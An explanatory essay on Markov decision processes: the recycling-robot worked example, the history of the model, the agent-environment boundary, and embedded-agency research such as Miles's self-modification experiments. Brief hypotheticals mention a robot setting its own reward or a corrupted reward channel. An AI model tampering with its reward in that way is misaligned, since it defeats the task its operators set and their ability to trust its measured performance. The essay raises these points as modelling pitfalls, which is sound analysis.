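# Markov decision processes as models of real agents: what they assume and where the assumptions fail

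## What a Markov decision process is and what it assumes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. At each step the agent observes the state of the world and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and the world moves to a new state. The model grew out of operations research in the 1950s, where mathematicians applied it to machine repairs and catalogue mailings. It is now the standard way to set up a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers also use it to describe how animals and people choose.

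The name comes from the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the present state and chance. An MDP adds choices and rewards to this.

### The parts of the model

*The Fundamental Theorem*, a lecture from a course on reinforcement learning theory, defines an MDP as a list of five things, (S, A, P, r, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is the information that, in the model, fixes the probabilities of what happens next once an action is given.
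- A is the set of actions, and A(s) the actions open to the agent in state s.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function: the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state s and the action a.
- r(s, a, s′) is the reward the agent can expect when action a takes it from s to s′.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies two steps away counts as 8.1 now.

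The environment is everything the agent interacts with. The definition is broad. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) point out that an action may be a voltage on a robot's motor or a decision to go to graduate school, and that a state may be a raw sensor reading or the condition of being unsure where an object is. The steps don't have to be equal lengths of time.

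The same chapter contains a small example, a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Sutton and Barto leave most of its numbers as letters, which are replaced with specific values here. The robot's battery is either high or low. In both states the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. A search that starts with a high battery earns 2, and the battery stays high with probability 0.9 and drops to low with probability 0.1. A search that starts with a low battery has a 0.6 probability of earning 2 and leaving the battery low. With probability 0.4, the battery runs out, and the robot earns −3 and is rescued and returned to a high battery. Waiting earns 1 and leaves the battery level unchanged. Recharging earns 0 and gives a high battery. The discount factor is 0.9.

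### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks its actions. In the most general case, the rule can depend on every past observation and action. A stationary policy depends only on the present state and applies the same rule at every step. A deterministic policy picks actions without any randomness.

The value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward:

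V^π(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in s and following π.

This endless sum is finite as long as the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. If the robot always waits, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9.

The sum has a property on which all the theory rests: the total from now on equals the present reward plus γ times the total from the next step on. For a fixed policy this gives one linear equation per state. Jamieson, in lecture slides from the University of Washington, solves the matching system for pairs of states and actions with a single matrix inversion. If the agent instead takes the best action at every step, the equation becomes

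V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ).

This is the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It says that the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. A finite MDP has exactly one set of values that satisfies the equation in every state. An agent that has these values needs to look only one step ahead, because V(s′) already accounts for all later rewards.

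For the robot there are two equations. V(high) is the larger of

- search: 2 + 0.9 × (0.9 V(high) + 0.1 V(low))
- wait: 1 + 0.9 V(high)

and V(low) is the largest of

- search: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.6 V(low) + 0.4 V(high))
- wait: 1 + 0.9 V(low)
- recharge: 0.9 V(high).

Suppose the best plan is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Then V(low) = 0.9 V(high), and substituting this into the search line for the high battery gives V(high) = 2 + 0.81 V(high) + 0.081 V(high). So 0.109 V(high) = 2, which makes V(high) about 18.35 and V(low) about 16.51. This plan is indeed the best, because taking any other action once and then returning to the plan gives a lower value. With a high battery, waiting gives 1 + 0.9 × 18.35 = 17.51, which is less than 18.35. With a low battery, searching gives 15.52 and waiting gives 15.86, both less than 16.51.

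When the battery is low, recharging earns nothing at that step, searching earns nothing on average (the 1.2 gained from cans cancels the 1.2 lost to rescues), and waiting earns 1. A robot with γ = 0 would therefore wait forever. The far-sighted robot gives up that 1 and recharges because a high battery is worth more later.

With two choices in one state and three in the other, the robot has only six stationary deterministic policies, few enough to work out in full:

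| When high | When low | Value with a high battery | Value with a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | recharge | 18.35 | 16.51 |
| search | search | 16.73 | 13.09 |
| search | wait | 15.26 | 10.00 |
| wait | wait | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| wait | recharge | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| wait | search | 10.00 | 7.83 |

The ranking depends on the numbers. If a search from a low battery left the battery low with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, searching in both states would narrowly be the best policy, worth 16.61 from a low battery against 16.51 for recharging. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's interactive version, *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, has its own settings and shows the same kind of switch when a transition probability changes to 0.9. In that version, searching and recharging tie in the low state when a rescue carries no penalty.

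### Why a simple policy is enough

In the table, one policy is best in both columns, which illustrates a general result. In any MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, some deterministic stationary policy is, from every state, at least as good as any other policy, including policies that remember the entire past and policies that randomise.

The proof has three steps, which *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020), a paper on testing the model statistically, also follows. The first step shows that using the history gains nothing. For any policy that uses the history, and any starting state, there is a second policy that depends only on the present state and the time step, and that chooses each action with the same probability as the original does, on average, in that state at that time step. Both policies then have the same probability of reaching each combination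 of state and action at every time step, so they earn the same expected reward. The second step treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as a procedure that turns one guess at the values into another. If two guesses differ by at most d, the outputs differ by at most γd. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the procedure leaves exactly one set of values unchanged. No policy can earn more than those values, because no action can beat the maximum at any time step. The third step selects an action that attains the maximum in each state. The policy that always takes these actions earns exactly the values from the second step.

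Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, give a version of the proof that a computer has checked line by line. The result also makes MDPs practical, because a stationary deterministic policy is a list with one action per state, whereas a history-dependent policy may have to keep track of everything that has happened (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

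But the theorem can fail when the objective or the kind of state changes. Suppose the agent wants steady income as well as high income, so its objective subtracts a penalty for the variance of its total reward. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that over a fixed number of steps, the best policy may then have to depend on the rewards collected so far. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) points out that in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), where the agent sees the state only through incomplete observations, there is in general no stationary policy that is best from every state at once.

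### From machine repair to reinforcement learning

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) described the general setting: a physical system, a set of numbers that determine its state, and decisions to be made at certain times. The model got its name three years later at the RAND Corporation, in *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957). Bellman had a problem of equipment replacement in mind. A machine produces items, some of them defective, and sometimes breaks down. The trouble can come from several sources. The state records, for each source, how many items the machine has made since someone last examined that source. The decisions are to carry on, to inspect, or to replace parts.

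Bellman's equation for this problem had no discount factor. He computed the best total over N remaining steps from the best total over N − 1. Under a condition which ensures that the states form one interlinked system, he proved that the total grows in proportion to N and that the best policy settles into a steady one as N increases. The robot's best policy also settles, even with discounting. With one or two steps left, a robot with a low battery should wait, because there isn't enough time for a recharge to be worthwhile. With three or more steps left, it should recharge. So the best policy can ignore the number of steps left only when the end is far off or never comes.

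Computing values backwards in this way is called value iteration, and its first large commercial use was at the retailer Sears, Roebuck. Howard (2002), in a memoir first printed in 1978, recalls a model of catalogue mailing with about 50 states and one transition per season. The reward was the marginal profit minus the cost of the catalogues, and the transition probabilities came from the company's addressing-machine records. The best policy differed from the one in use and, like the robot's, did not maximise the immediate return. Its expected gain was a few percent, worth several million dollars a year.

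Those runs were slow on vacuum-tube computers, so Howard looked for a more direct method and published policy iteration in a book, Howard (1960). It starts with any policy, computes its values, switches to whichever actions look best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. For the robot, suppose the first policy is "always wait", which is worth 10 in both states. Given those values, searching is better when the battery is high. The new policy is worth 15.26 when the battery is high and 10 when it is low, which makes recharging the better action when it is low. The next round changes nothing, so the method has found the best policy after two revisions.

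Both methods need P and r in advance. Reinforcement learning still models the problem as an MDP but doesn't have this requirement, because the agent learns from the rewards and transitions it encounters. The earliest work of this kind that Sutton and Barto know of is Andreae's, from 1969, and the approach spread after Chris Watkins recast learning in terms of MDPs in 1989. MDPs are still the entry point to the field. Bista's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, which extends to language models trained to reason, devotes its second chapter to them.

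### Where the assumptions enter

The Bellman equation is short, and most of what it takes for granted shows in what its symbols leave out.

The first assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. The max, which represents the agent's choice, is outside P and r, which describe how the environment responds. The robot's battery belongs to the environment, but the program that compares searching with waiting does not, and no transition can damage, read or rewrite that program. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and the calculation of its reward. An embedded agent, which is itself part of the environment it acts on, does not fit this assumption neatly.

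The max also compares what would follow from every action in A(s), which requires free action selection. Every listed action must be available, the robot must carry it out as chosen, and the choice must not share a hidden cause with the outcome. If a caretaker had sent the robot to search only just after lunch, when cans were lying about, the recorded average of 2 per search might not hold for a search at nine in the morning.

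The probability P(s′ | s, a) depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to be sufficient, meaning that given s and a, the history must add nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward. This is the Markov property. Sutton and Barto prefer to see it as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, since a modeller who finds that the past matters can put more of the past into the state. The robot's two-level battery gauge may well violate this property. A battery that has only just dropped to low will probably outlast one that has been low for three searches, but the model treats them alike.

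The policy π also doesn't appear after the conditioning bar, so the model assumes that the policy affects the environment only through the actions the robot takes. A search has the same expected yield whether the robot searches all day or once a week. In a real office, staff who notice that the robot always comes round may start leaving cans on the floor for it, and the yield of a search would then depend on the robot's habits.

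A Markov decision process represents time as steps from one state, s, to the next, s′. The state s that the agent observed is still the state when the action takes effect, however long the agent took to find the maximum. The discount factor γ applies once per step, so an hour on the charger and a minute of waiting, each modelled as one step, count as the same delay unless the modeller adjusts for it.

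Finally, neither P nor r has a date attached, and the same function V stands on both sides of the equation. The rules stay fixed, a condition with the name of stationarity. Batteries age. If the chance that a search leaves the battery high slips from 0.9 to 0.7 over a year, the value 18.35 describes a robot that no longer exists. (A stationary policy is something else, a rule of choice that ignores the date. The theorem recommends such a policy because the environment is stationary.)

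### Three things to do with the model

Whether a broken assumption matters depends on what someone wants from the MDP, and there are three quite different things to want.

When an MDP is used to define a problem, its assumptions hold by definition. The robot above has two battery levels because the example gives it two, and no fact about real batteries could make this false. Games are well suited to this use. Sutton and Barto observe that the rules of backgammon supply both the probabilities and a Markov state. But the game has about 10²⁰ positions, so an exact solution would take a fast computer thousands of years.

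One can also use an MDP to compute a solution to a problem that exists outside the model. The model can then be good even if its assumptions are false, because we judge it by how well the resulting policy performs. Sears's model, for example, could produce a good policy even if its 50 states left out relevant facts about customers. A trial on a selected and closely monitored group supported the new policy, and Howard reports that when the company put it into general use, the results came close to the predictions. These results are strong evidence for the policy but weaker evidence that customers' behavior satisfies the Markov assumption.

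The third use is to describe a real agent, such as a rat, a shopper or a piece of software. Someone who uses the model this way claims that the agent has particular states and actions, receives particular rewards, and chooses its actions by some policy defined on those states. Each assumption is then a factual claim that may be wrong, so *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* treats the Markov property as a hypothesis and tests it against recorded decisions.

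The effect of modeling the battery with only two levels depends on how the model is used. In the stated problem, two levels are correct. If a designer computes a two-level policy for a robot whose battery really has ten, the robot may perform slightly worse because it recharges somewhat too early or too late, and the designer can measure the loss by running it. An observer trying to explain the behavior of a ten-level robot might group levels one to five as "low". If the robot recharges at levels one to three and searches above that, the observer will see it sometimes recharge and sometimes search in what looks like the same state. Since an optimal agent has no reason to vary its action in a given state unless two actions tie, the observer may wrongly conclude that the robot is indifferent between them or makes mistakes.

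A model can also predict well but be a poor guide to choosing actions. The average from the robot's recorded lunchtime searches describes and predicts its days well as long as the caretaker keeps sending it out at lunchtime. If an engineer puts that average into the Bellman equation and lets the robot search whenever the equation recommends it, the robot will collect fewer cans than predicted.

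## Deciding what counts as the agent and what as its environment

Anyone who models a real agent as an MDP has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins before choosing states and actions, because this boundary limits what they can be. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and rewards from it.

### The rule of control

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This rule usually puts the boundary well inside the body. A robot's control program can choose the voltage it sends to a motor, but it can't choose how fast the wheel turns, because that also depends on friction, the load and the battery. An animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs are part of the environment for the same reason.

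The source of reward is also part of the environment, even when it is in the same body as the agent. If the recycling robot could set its own reward, it could give itself 2 at every step without collecting any cans, and there would be no problem left to solve.

The rule depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. A Rubik's cube is part of a person's environment even if that person knows exactly how it works, and they may still be unable to solve it. Sutton and Barto also allow us to draw the boundary in different places for different purposes. One program in a robot may decide to search while another steers the wheels, and the first program's decision is then part of the second program's state.

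Whether an agent can change something "arbitrarily" is a matter of degree, however, and the degree can change. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment. A new robot might send commands to its wheels and observe whether it reaches the charger. Once it reaches the charger every time, a modeller can treat "recharge" as a single action, as the running example does.

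### What changes when the line moves

Suppose the recycling robot has a cut-off circuit that stops its wheels whenever the battery is low. The robot searches when the battery is high and waits when it is low, a policy with a value of 15.26 from a high battery and 10 from a low one. If the agent is the planning program alone, the circuit belongs to the environment, waiting is the only action in the low state, and the robot's policy is optimal. If the agent is the program and the circuit together, recharging is also possible in the low state. The best policy then has values of 18.35 and 16.51, so the same behaviour is no longer optimal. The rule of control favours the first model because the program can't override the circuit, but an engineer deciding whether to remove the circuit needs the second.

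Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, found the same problem in the theory of learning algorithms. Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink the screen image before they process it. If the shrinking counts as the environment's last step, the states are the small images, and two screens that look identical after shrinking share one value. If it counts as the agent's first step, the states are the full-sized images, and the same two screens may have different values.

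Jiang's smallest example has one action and lasts one step. Two situations, A and B, are equally likely. The action earns 1 in A and 0 in B, but the learner cannot tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the distinction is lost inside the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is wrong every time. If it is lost in the environment, there is only one state, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and 0.5 is its correct value.

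In this example, where there is only one action, a standard guarantee is that the learner will earn at least the best possible value minus twice the square root of its mean squared error. With the first boundary the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25, or −0.5. With the second it is 0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases, because it has no choice to make. Jiang concludes that the boundary doesn't affect how the algorithm behaves but does affect what theorists can prove about it. He therefore derives guarantees that refer to states and actions only through the learner's predictions, averaged over naturally collected data. In the example these guarantees are 0.5 wherever the boundary is.

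The line is no clearer when the agent is a person. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. In a 2020 essay, *What is an agent?*, Anna Harutyunyan pointed out that one can plausibly include the stick in the agent or leave it out, a point that Abel, Barreto and colleagues take up in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). If the stick is outside the agent, the actions are movements of the hand, the observations are pressures on the palm, and the way the stick bends is part of the transition function. If it is inside, the actions are movements of the tip and the observations are what the tip touches.

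These examples suggest checking whether a conclusion about an agent changes when we move the boundary between the agent and its environment. If it does, as the judgment of the robot's policy did, the conclusion is partly about where we drew the boundary. A prediction of what the agent will physically do should stay the same.

### Whether a thermostat is an agent

Abel and colleagues go further. They argue that even the question of whether something is an agent has an answer only relative to a frame, by which they mean a set of prior commitments about what to count. They start from a definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions, and they use a thermostat as their main example:

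- An agent has a boundary. One could draw the thermostat's boundary in several places, for example around the box on the wall or around the box and the heater.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Kenton and colleagues (2023) developed a method for finding agents in a diagram of causes and effects, and its answer depends on which variables the diagram contains. A diagram that includes the householder who set the dial may make the thermostat look like a mere relay.
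- An agent has a goal. But one can attribute a goal to anything that has outputs. Even a broken thermostat that always gives the output "20 degrees" has, on this reading, the goal of giving that output. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone can't rule it out.
- An agent adapts. The thermostat's output changes with the temperature, which looks like adaptation. The rule that connects the two never changes, which looks like the lack of it.

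Since each condition needs a choice that they regard as arbitrary, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency as a whole depends on the frame.

We can test this by experimenting on the thermostat. If someone opens a window in winter, a working thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, and one with a stuck output does not. If someone rewires the heater so that "on" cools the room, the working thermostat keeps calling for heat while the room gets colder. These results are the same in every frame. The choice of frame affects only whether we call a device that handles the window but not the rewiring "adaptive". The argument therefore shows that the label depends on a criterion, which is less surprising than it sounds. In physics, two observers may disagree about the speed of a train, but they can use a formula to convert one answer into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such formula, and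 they acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim.

The word "arbitrary" is the weakest part of the argument. The zero reward function is consistent with every behaviour and so predicts none. Assuming that a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees lets us predict what it will do when the window opens. Assuming that the broken one has a goal adds nothing to knowing that its output is stuck. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we should treat a system as an agent when it is useful to do so. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way of choosing between frames, but leave open which principles are defensible. If predictive power is a good principle, a modeller still has to choose a frame, but the choice isn't arbitrary because some frames are better than others.

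Under other definitions, a thermostat is not an agent. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), it falls short of the minimum because it only compares the temperature with a set value and does not weigh what the difference means in its situation. This disagreement between definitions is weak evidence that agency itself is relative. The 2026 definition could be seen as a stricter frame, but definitions would also disagree if "agent" were simply an ambiguous word.

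A modeller can leave this dispute unresolved. An MDP of the thermostat might have two states, cold and warm, two actions, on and off, and a reward for warmth minus the cost of fuel. It predicts that the heater will come on in the cold, and anyone can check whether it does. The modeller does have to state the boundary between agent and environment and the reward, because someone who chose them differently could reach other conclusions from the same temperature record.

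### A standard environment but no standard agent

The boundary is hard to draw partly because the theory describes the environment in far more detail than the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the MDP and its variants are the standard mathematical models of an environment, but that there is no agreed model of an agent. Q-learning, a popular algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, is one way to build an agent, but it isn't a general model of one. The paper calls this one-sided focus the "environment spotlight".

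The policy is the closest thing to a model of the agent in an MDP, but it specifies only which action the agent takes in each state. Two recycling robots could have the same policy even if one looked up its actions in a list and the other solved the Bellman equation afresh at every step. The second would need more memory and electricity, and it would break down in different ways. These differences do not appear in the MDP unless the modeller puts them into the environment.

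The second dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. This idea comes naturally with MDPs, since every finite MDP has a best policy. The third is the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single number. Abel and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Bowling and others that a reward function can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first axiom requires a ranking between any two outcomes, so it fails for a person who thinks that happiness and justice can't be compared. Another rules out some attitudes to risk that people commonly have. Abel and colleagues recommend dropping the first two dogmas and treating the third with care, so they criticise how researchers use MDPs rather than the mathematics.

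### When the environment can reach the agent

So far we have moved the line between agent and environment, but always assumed that the environment can't interfere with the agent itself. *Agency in Physics* (2020) explains why this can only be an approximation. On its account, describing events in terms of agency means disregarding some of the physical links between them. A physicist who says "if we compress the gas, its temperature rises" treats the compression as a free starting point, although the hand on the piston obeys physical laws too. Taking the maximum over actions in the Bellman equation treats the agent's action in a similar way. The description works as long as the links it leaves out don't matter much.

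Demski and Garrabrant (2019) object in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real agent is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage it, copy it or read its contents. It also has to fit inside the world it is trying to predict.

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis, turns the objection into seven conditions for reinforcement learning to be fully applicable. By this he means, for example, that simulations are accurate and that proofs about the algorithms hold. An ordinary office could break all of them for the recycling robot:

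| Condition | How the robot could break it |
|---|---|
| Nothing can destroy the agent. | It falls down the stairs. |
| Its actuators, the parts it acts with, never change. | A wheel jams. |
| Its sensors never change. | Someone fits a second camera. |
| Other agents can neither see nor change its learning algorithm and parameters. | A technician updates its software. |
| It has enough parameters to model the environment extensively. | The office is too complicated for its memory. |
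| Reward reaches it through a well-specified channel that nothing can corrupt. | Its can counter also counts coffee cups. |
| No single action permanently forfeits more than a small amount of value. | It drives out of the front door and can't get back in. |

Some of these conditions are easier to do without than others. An MDP can represent death. Suppose an empty battery destroys the robot, with no rescue and no penalty. We add a state called "destroyed", which the robot never leaves and in which it earns 0. If the robot otherwise follows its best plan, searching with a low battery is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 16.51, or 10.12. Recharging is worth 16.51, so the robot recharges.

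The modeller has to choose the reward after destruction carefully. If a robot received −1 at every step for the electricity it used and no reward for collecting cans, staying switched on would be worth −10 and being destroyed would be worth 0, so the best policy would be to head for the stairs, where a fall would destroy it.

Death is a harder problem for a robot that learns by trial and error. The calculation above used known probabilities, but this robot would have to discover that an empty battery is fatal by letting its own run out, and it could not then use what it had learned. Death breaks the first and last of Miles's conditions, and both are mainly problems for agents that learn in this way.

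Changes to the body are an intermediate case. A modeller can represent a jammed wheel by duplicating every state and having commands to the wheel do nothing in the copies. Miles grants that such methods work but considers them unnatural, because only the robot has changed, not the office. A more serious problem arises when the environment changes the program that chooses the actions, because no transition in an MDP can do that.

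Miles's alternative model allows such transitions. An agent consists of a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain". The brain takes the reward, the perceptions and the available actions, and returns an action and an updated brain for the next step. The transition function takes the state, the list of agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. It can therefore add or delete agents, or alter their sensors, actions or brains. Seen from outside, the whole system is a Markov chain, because the rules for choosing actions are now part of what evolves.

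Miles tried the model in a ten-by-ten grid where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal. Q-learning agents usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one to explore. One square contains "whisky", which permanently raises the probability of exploring to 0.9. The standard Q-learning agent had no way to avoid it. When Miles added "java", which brings the probability back down to 0.05, the agent learned to drink the java and stay away from the whisky. But when he added "soap", which erases the agent's table of learned values, it failed again. An agent can learn about damage to its behaviour as long as the damage doesn't erase what it has learned.

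Miles's algorithm, just-copy-it, makes a simplified clone of itself, sends the clone onto the suspicious square and watches how much reward it earns. If the clone does better than the original, the original accepts the change. This agent learned to avoid the soap and generally avoided the whisky, although in one run the clone was lucky and the original drank it. In a second environment, agents sorted files alongside programs that could alter the agents. A Q-learner that could run the programs lost its ability to sort and earned nothing, while one that couldn't run them did reasonably well. The copying agent ran the program that gave it a faster sorting method and avoided the two harmful ones.

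These tests show that the model can express the problem. They are weaker evidence for the solution, because the copying agent started with the ability to make and delete clones and with extra sensors that identified which squares or files would modify it. Miles notes that the agent would fail against a change that does harm only after a very long time, or against soap that also erased the memory of nearby agents. The agent also turned down a useful camera, because the camera required a larger table that took longer to fill than the trial lasted. The model itself has gaps, since reward still comes from outside the world and the model allows environments that make no sense, such as one in which two agents each have a sensor that reports the output of the other's sensor.

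### An agent simulated inside its environment

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) reply to the embedded-agency objection in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They start with an agent that is wholly part of its environment and ask when the usual model of agent and environment as two interacting systems still applies.

The paper's example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The next colour of each cell depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Although this rule is simple, suitable patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so an agent could in principle be one of these patterns. The agent in the paper is an automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Some cells hold its internal state, some serve as its input and some as its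 output. The grid's rule alone updates the internal state and produces the output.

The proof needs a condition on the boundary. To know the colour of one cell a step from now, we need that cell and its 8 neighbours. To know it two steps from now, we need the surrounding 24. The same holds for a block of cells. If the automaton's internal state occupies a ten-by-ten square, its state after one step also depends on the ring of 44 cells around it, and after two steps on the 96 cells nearest to it. Lewandowski and colleagues write Θ for the internal cells, X for the input cells and bᵏ(Θ) for the outside cells that help to determine the internal ones k steps later. The condition is that for some k,

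bᵏ(Θ) = X.

When nothing outside the automaton can affect its interior over k steps except through the input cells, the automaton's environment is a POMDP. The input is the observation, the output is the action, and the automaton behaves as a policy with internal memory.

How much this answers the objection depends on what counts as input. If the input is the entire ring of cells around the automaton, the condition is easy to satisfy, but "observation" then covers everything that happens to the agent. Even a pattern that crashes into the automaton and scrambles it is an observation, and the scrambled cells are its new internal state. The POMDP describes this correctly, but we learn little about an agent from it. If the input is a narrow channel, like a camera, the condition requires that nothing get in by any other route for k steps. That is a substantial claim about the world, and we would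 expect it to be false in Miles's soap and whisky cases.

A second problem is that the states of the POMDP in the proof are configurations of the whole grid, including the cells that make up the automaton, so the present state already fixes what the automaton will do next. To ask what a different action would have led to, we have to imagine someone overwriting the output cells by hand, and an agent reasoning about its own choice would have to imagine the same thing.

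The POMDP also has infinitely many states, while the automaton has finitely many. A hundred two-coloured cells have 2¹⁰⁰ configurations. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that for any given automaton, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. It couldn't, for example, keep an exact count of an unlimited series of flashes or, in general, hold a belief state over all the grid's possible configurations. The reply recovers the division into agent and environment but gives up Miles's fifth condition, that the agent has room to model its environment extensively. Making the agent bigger doesn't restore this condition, because the environment is still bigger.

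Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that such an agent should never stop learning, which fits the complaint about the second dogma. They prove this for an agent whose goal is what they call interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but also predictable from its past. The result depends largely on that goal, since their practical measure of interactivity falls to zero as soon as the agent's predictions stop changing. In their simulations, where an agent observed only its own actions, networks without nonlinear units sustained their interactivity and ordinary deep networks did not. These results don't show that an agent with a fixed task and an ordinary reward has to keep learning forever.

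### Memory left in the environment

An embedded agent can also benefit from its position by storing information in the world. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea by defining an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other particular observation earlier. In the paper's example, a reader folds the corner of a page. Whenever she finds a folded page, she can be sure that she saw it unfolded before.

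Martin and colleagues prove that if a history contains an artifact, one can remove at least one observation from it without losing any information about the next observation. The proof relies on the fact that the folded page already implies the unfolded one, so there is no need to remember both. The implication has to be certain, so a folded corner that a previous owner might have made doesn't count. They leave such partial evidence to future work.

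Martin and colleagues tested whether artifacts let an agent manage with less internal memory. Agents had to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, and each saw only a small, noisy image of the cells around it. The simpler agents estimated the value of each action with a weighted sum of pixels, using 16 to 576 weights per action. The others used small neural networks. The experiments compared agents that could see a path on the floor with agents that couldn't, with thirty runs per setting.

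When the shortest path was visible, a simple agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. By this measure, the path replaced up to 48 weights. The comparison is weak, though, because without a path no simple agent with fewer than 256 weights reached the goal. Simple agents also benefited, in at least one comparison each, from a random path, a misleading path that veered away before the goal, and a set of landmarks, so they can't merely have been following a line to the goal. The neural networks gained nothing from the misleading path.

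But these paths were on the floor from the start, not worn by anyone walking, so they gave the agent information it had never had. Martin and colleagues count them as read-only memory, though by that description a map on the wall would count too. The last experiment comes closer to ordinary memory, because the agent left its own trail, which slowly faded. Seeing the trail appeared to improve the total reward for agents of nearly every size, but the saving in memory was statistically significant only for agents with 256 weights. This test did not include the neural networks because they could not learn a good policy while the floor kept changing.

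A modeller could count the trail, like Bohr's stick, as part of the agent or part of its environment. The same is true of a file in which a language model keeps its notes. Suppose the recycling robot makes a chalk mark outside every office it has searched and skips the doors that have one. A cleaner can wipe the chalk away, so by the rule of control it belongs to the environment. If the modeller includes the marks in the state, a robot with no internal memory can avoid searching the same office twice. If the modeller leaves them out, the robot will seem to remember where it has been, and the model will be wrong about what it does after the marks are washed away.

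## Choosing the state and testing the Markov property

After drawing the boundary, the modeller has to choose a state with the Markov property, so that the past adds nothing to a prediction made from the present state and action. If sₜ, aₜ and rₜ are the state, action and reward at step t, this means that

P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | s₀, a₀, r₀, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ)

for every history that can occur.

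The model has to predict the next state, as Abel and colleagues note in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, so anything the modeller adds to the state is one more thing to predict. The recycling robot's battery temperature may help predict its charge, but a model that includes temperature also has to predict the next temperature, which may depend on the weather.

### Why the property is not empty

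Any process satisfies the Markov property if the state is defined as the full history, because the state then contains all the earlier history. Calling a process Markov can therefore seem uninformative.

This objection is mathematically correct, but a model with such a state is useless for learning. Majeed and Hutter pointed out in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2018) that an agent can reach the same state many times through different histories, but reaches each history only once. To estimate the probability of what follows a state, we need to see that state more than once. If the recycling robot reads one of two battery levels at each step and then either searches or waits, there are up to 4¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, more than a million.

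The empirical claim behind an MDP is that a small state that recurs often enough to learn about predicts the future as well as the full history does. This claim can be false. Practical learning programs for partially observable problems usually keep only a window of recent history or compress the history with a neural network. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) note in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* that the resulting state is not Markov. A language model with a limited context window also has to drop part of its history.

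### Two states that look alike

Even a slightly insufficient state can do serious damage. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), using an example with two states that look the same to the agent.

We can picture the states as two identical rooms, a and b. Action A takes the agent to room a and action B takes it to room b. The agent earns 1 when it changes rooms and −1 when it stays. An agent that could see which room it was in would change rooms at every step and earn 1 each time, for a total discounted reward of 10 when γ = 0.9.

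A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone. The two rooms give the same observation, so the only deterministic memoryless policies are "always A" and "always B". At best, the first action changes rooms and earns 1, and every later action earns −1. The best value is therefore 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or −8.

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always the same action, with a lucky start | −8 |
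| Flip a fair coin at every step | 0 |
| Alternate, with a wrong first action | 8 |
| Alternate, with a right first action | 10 |

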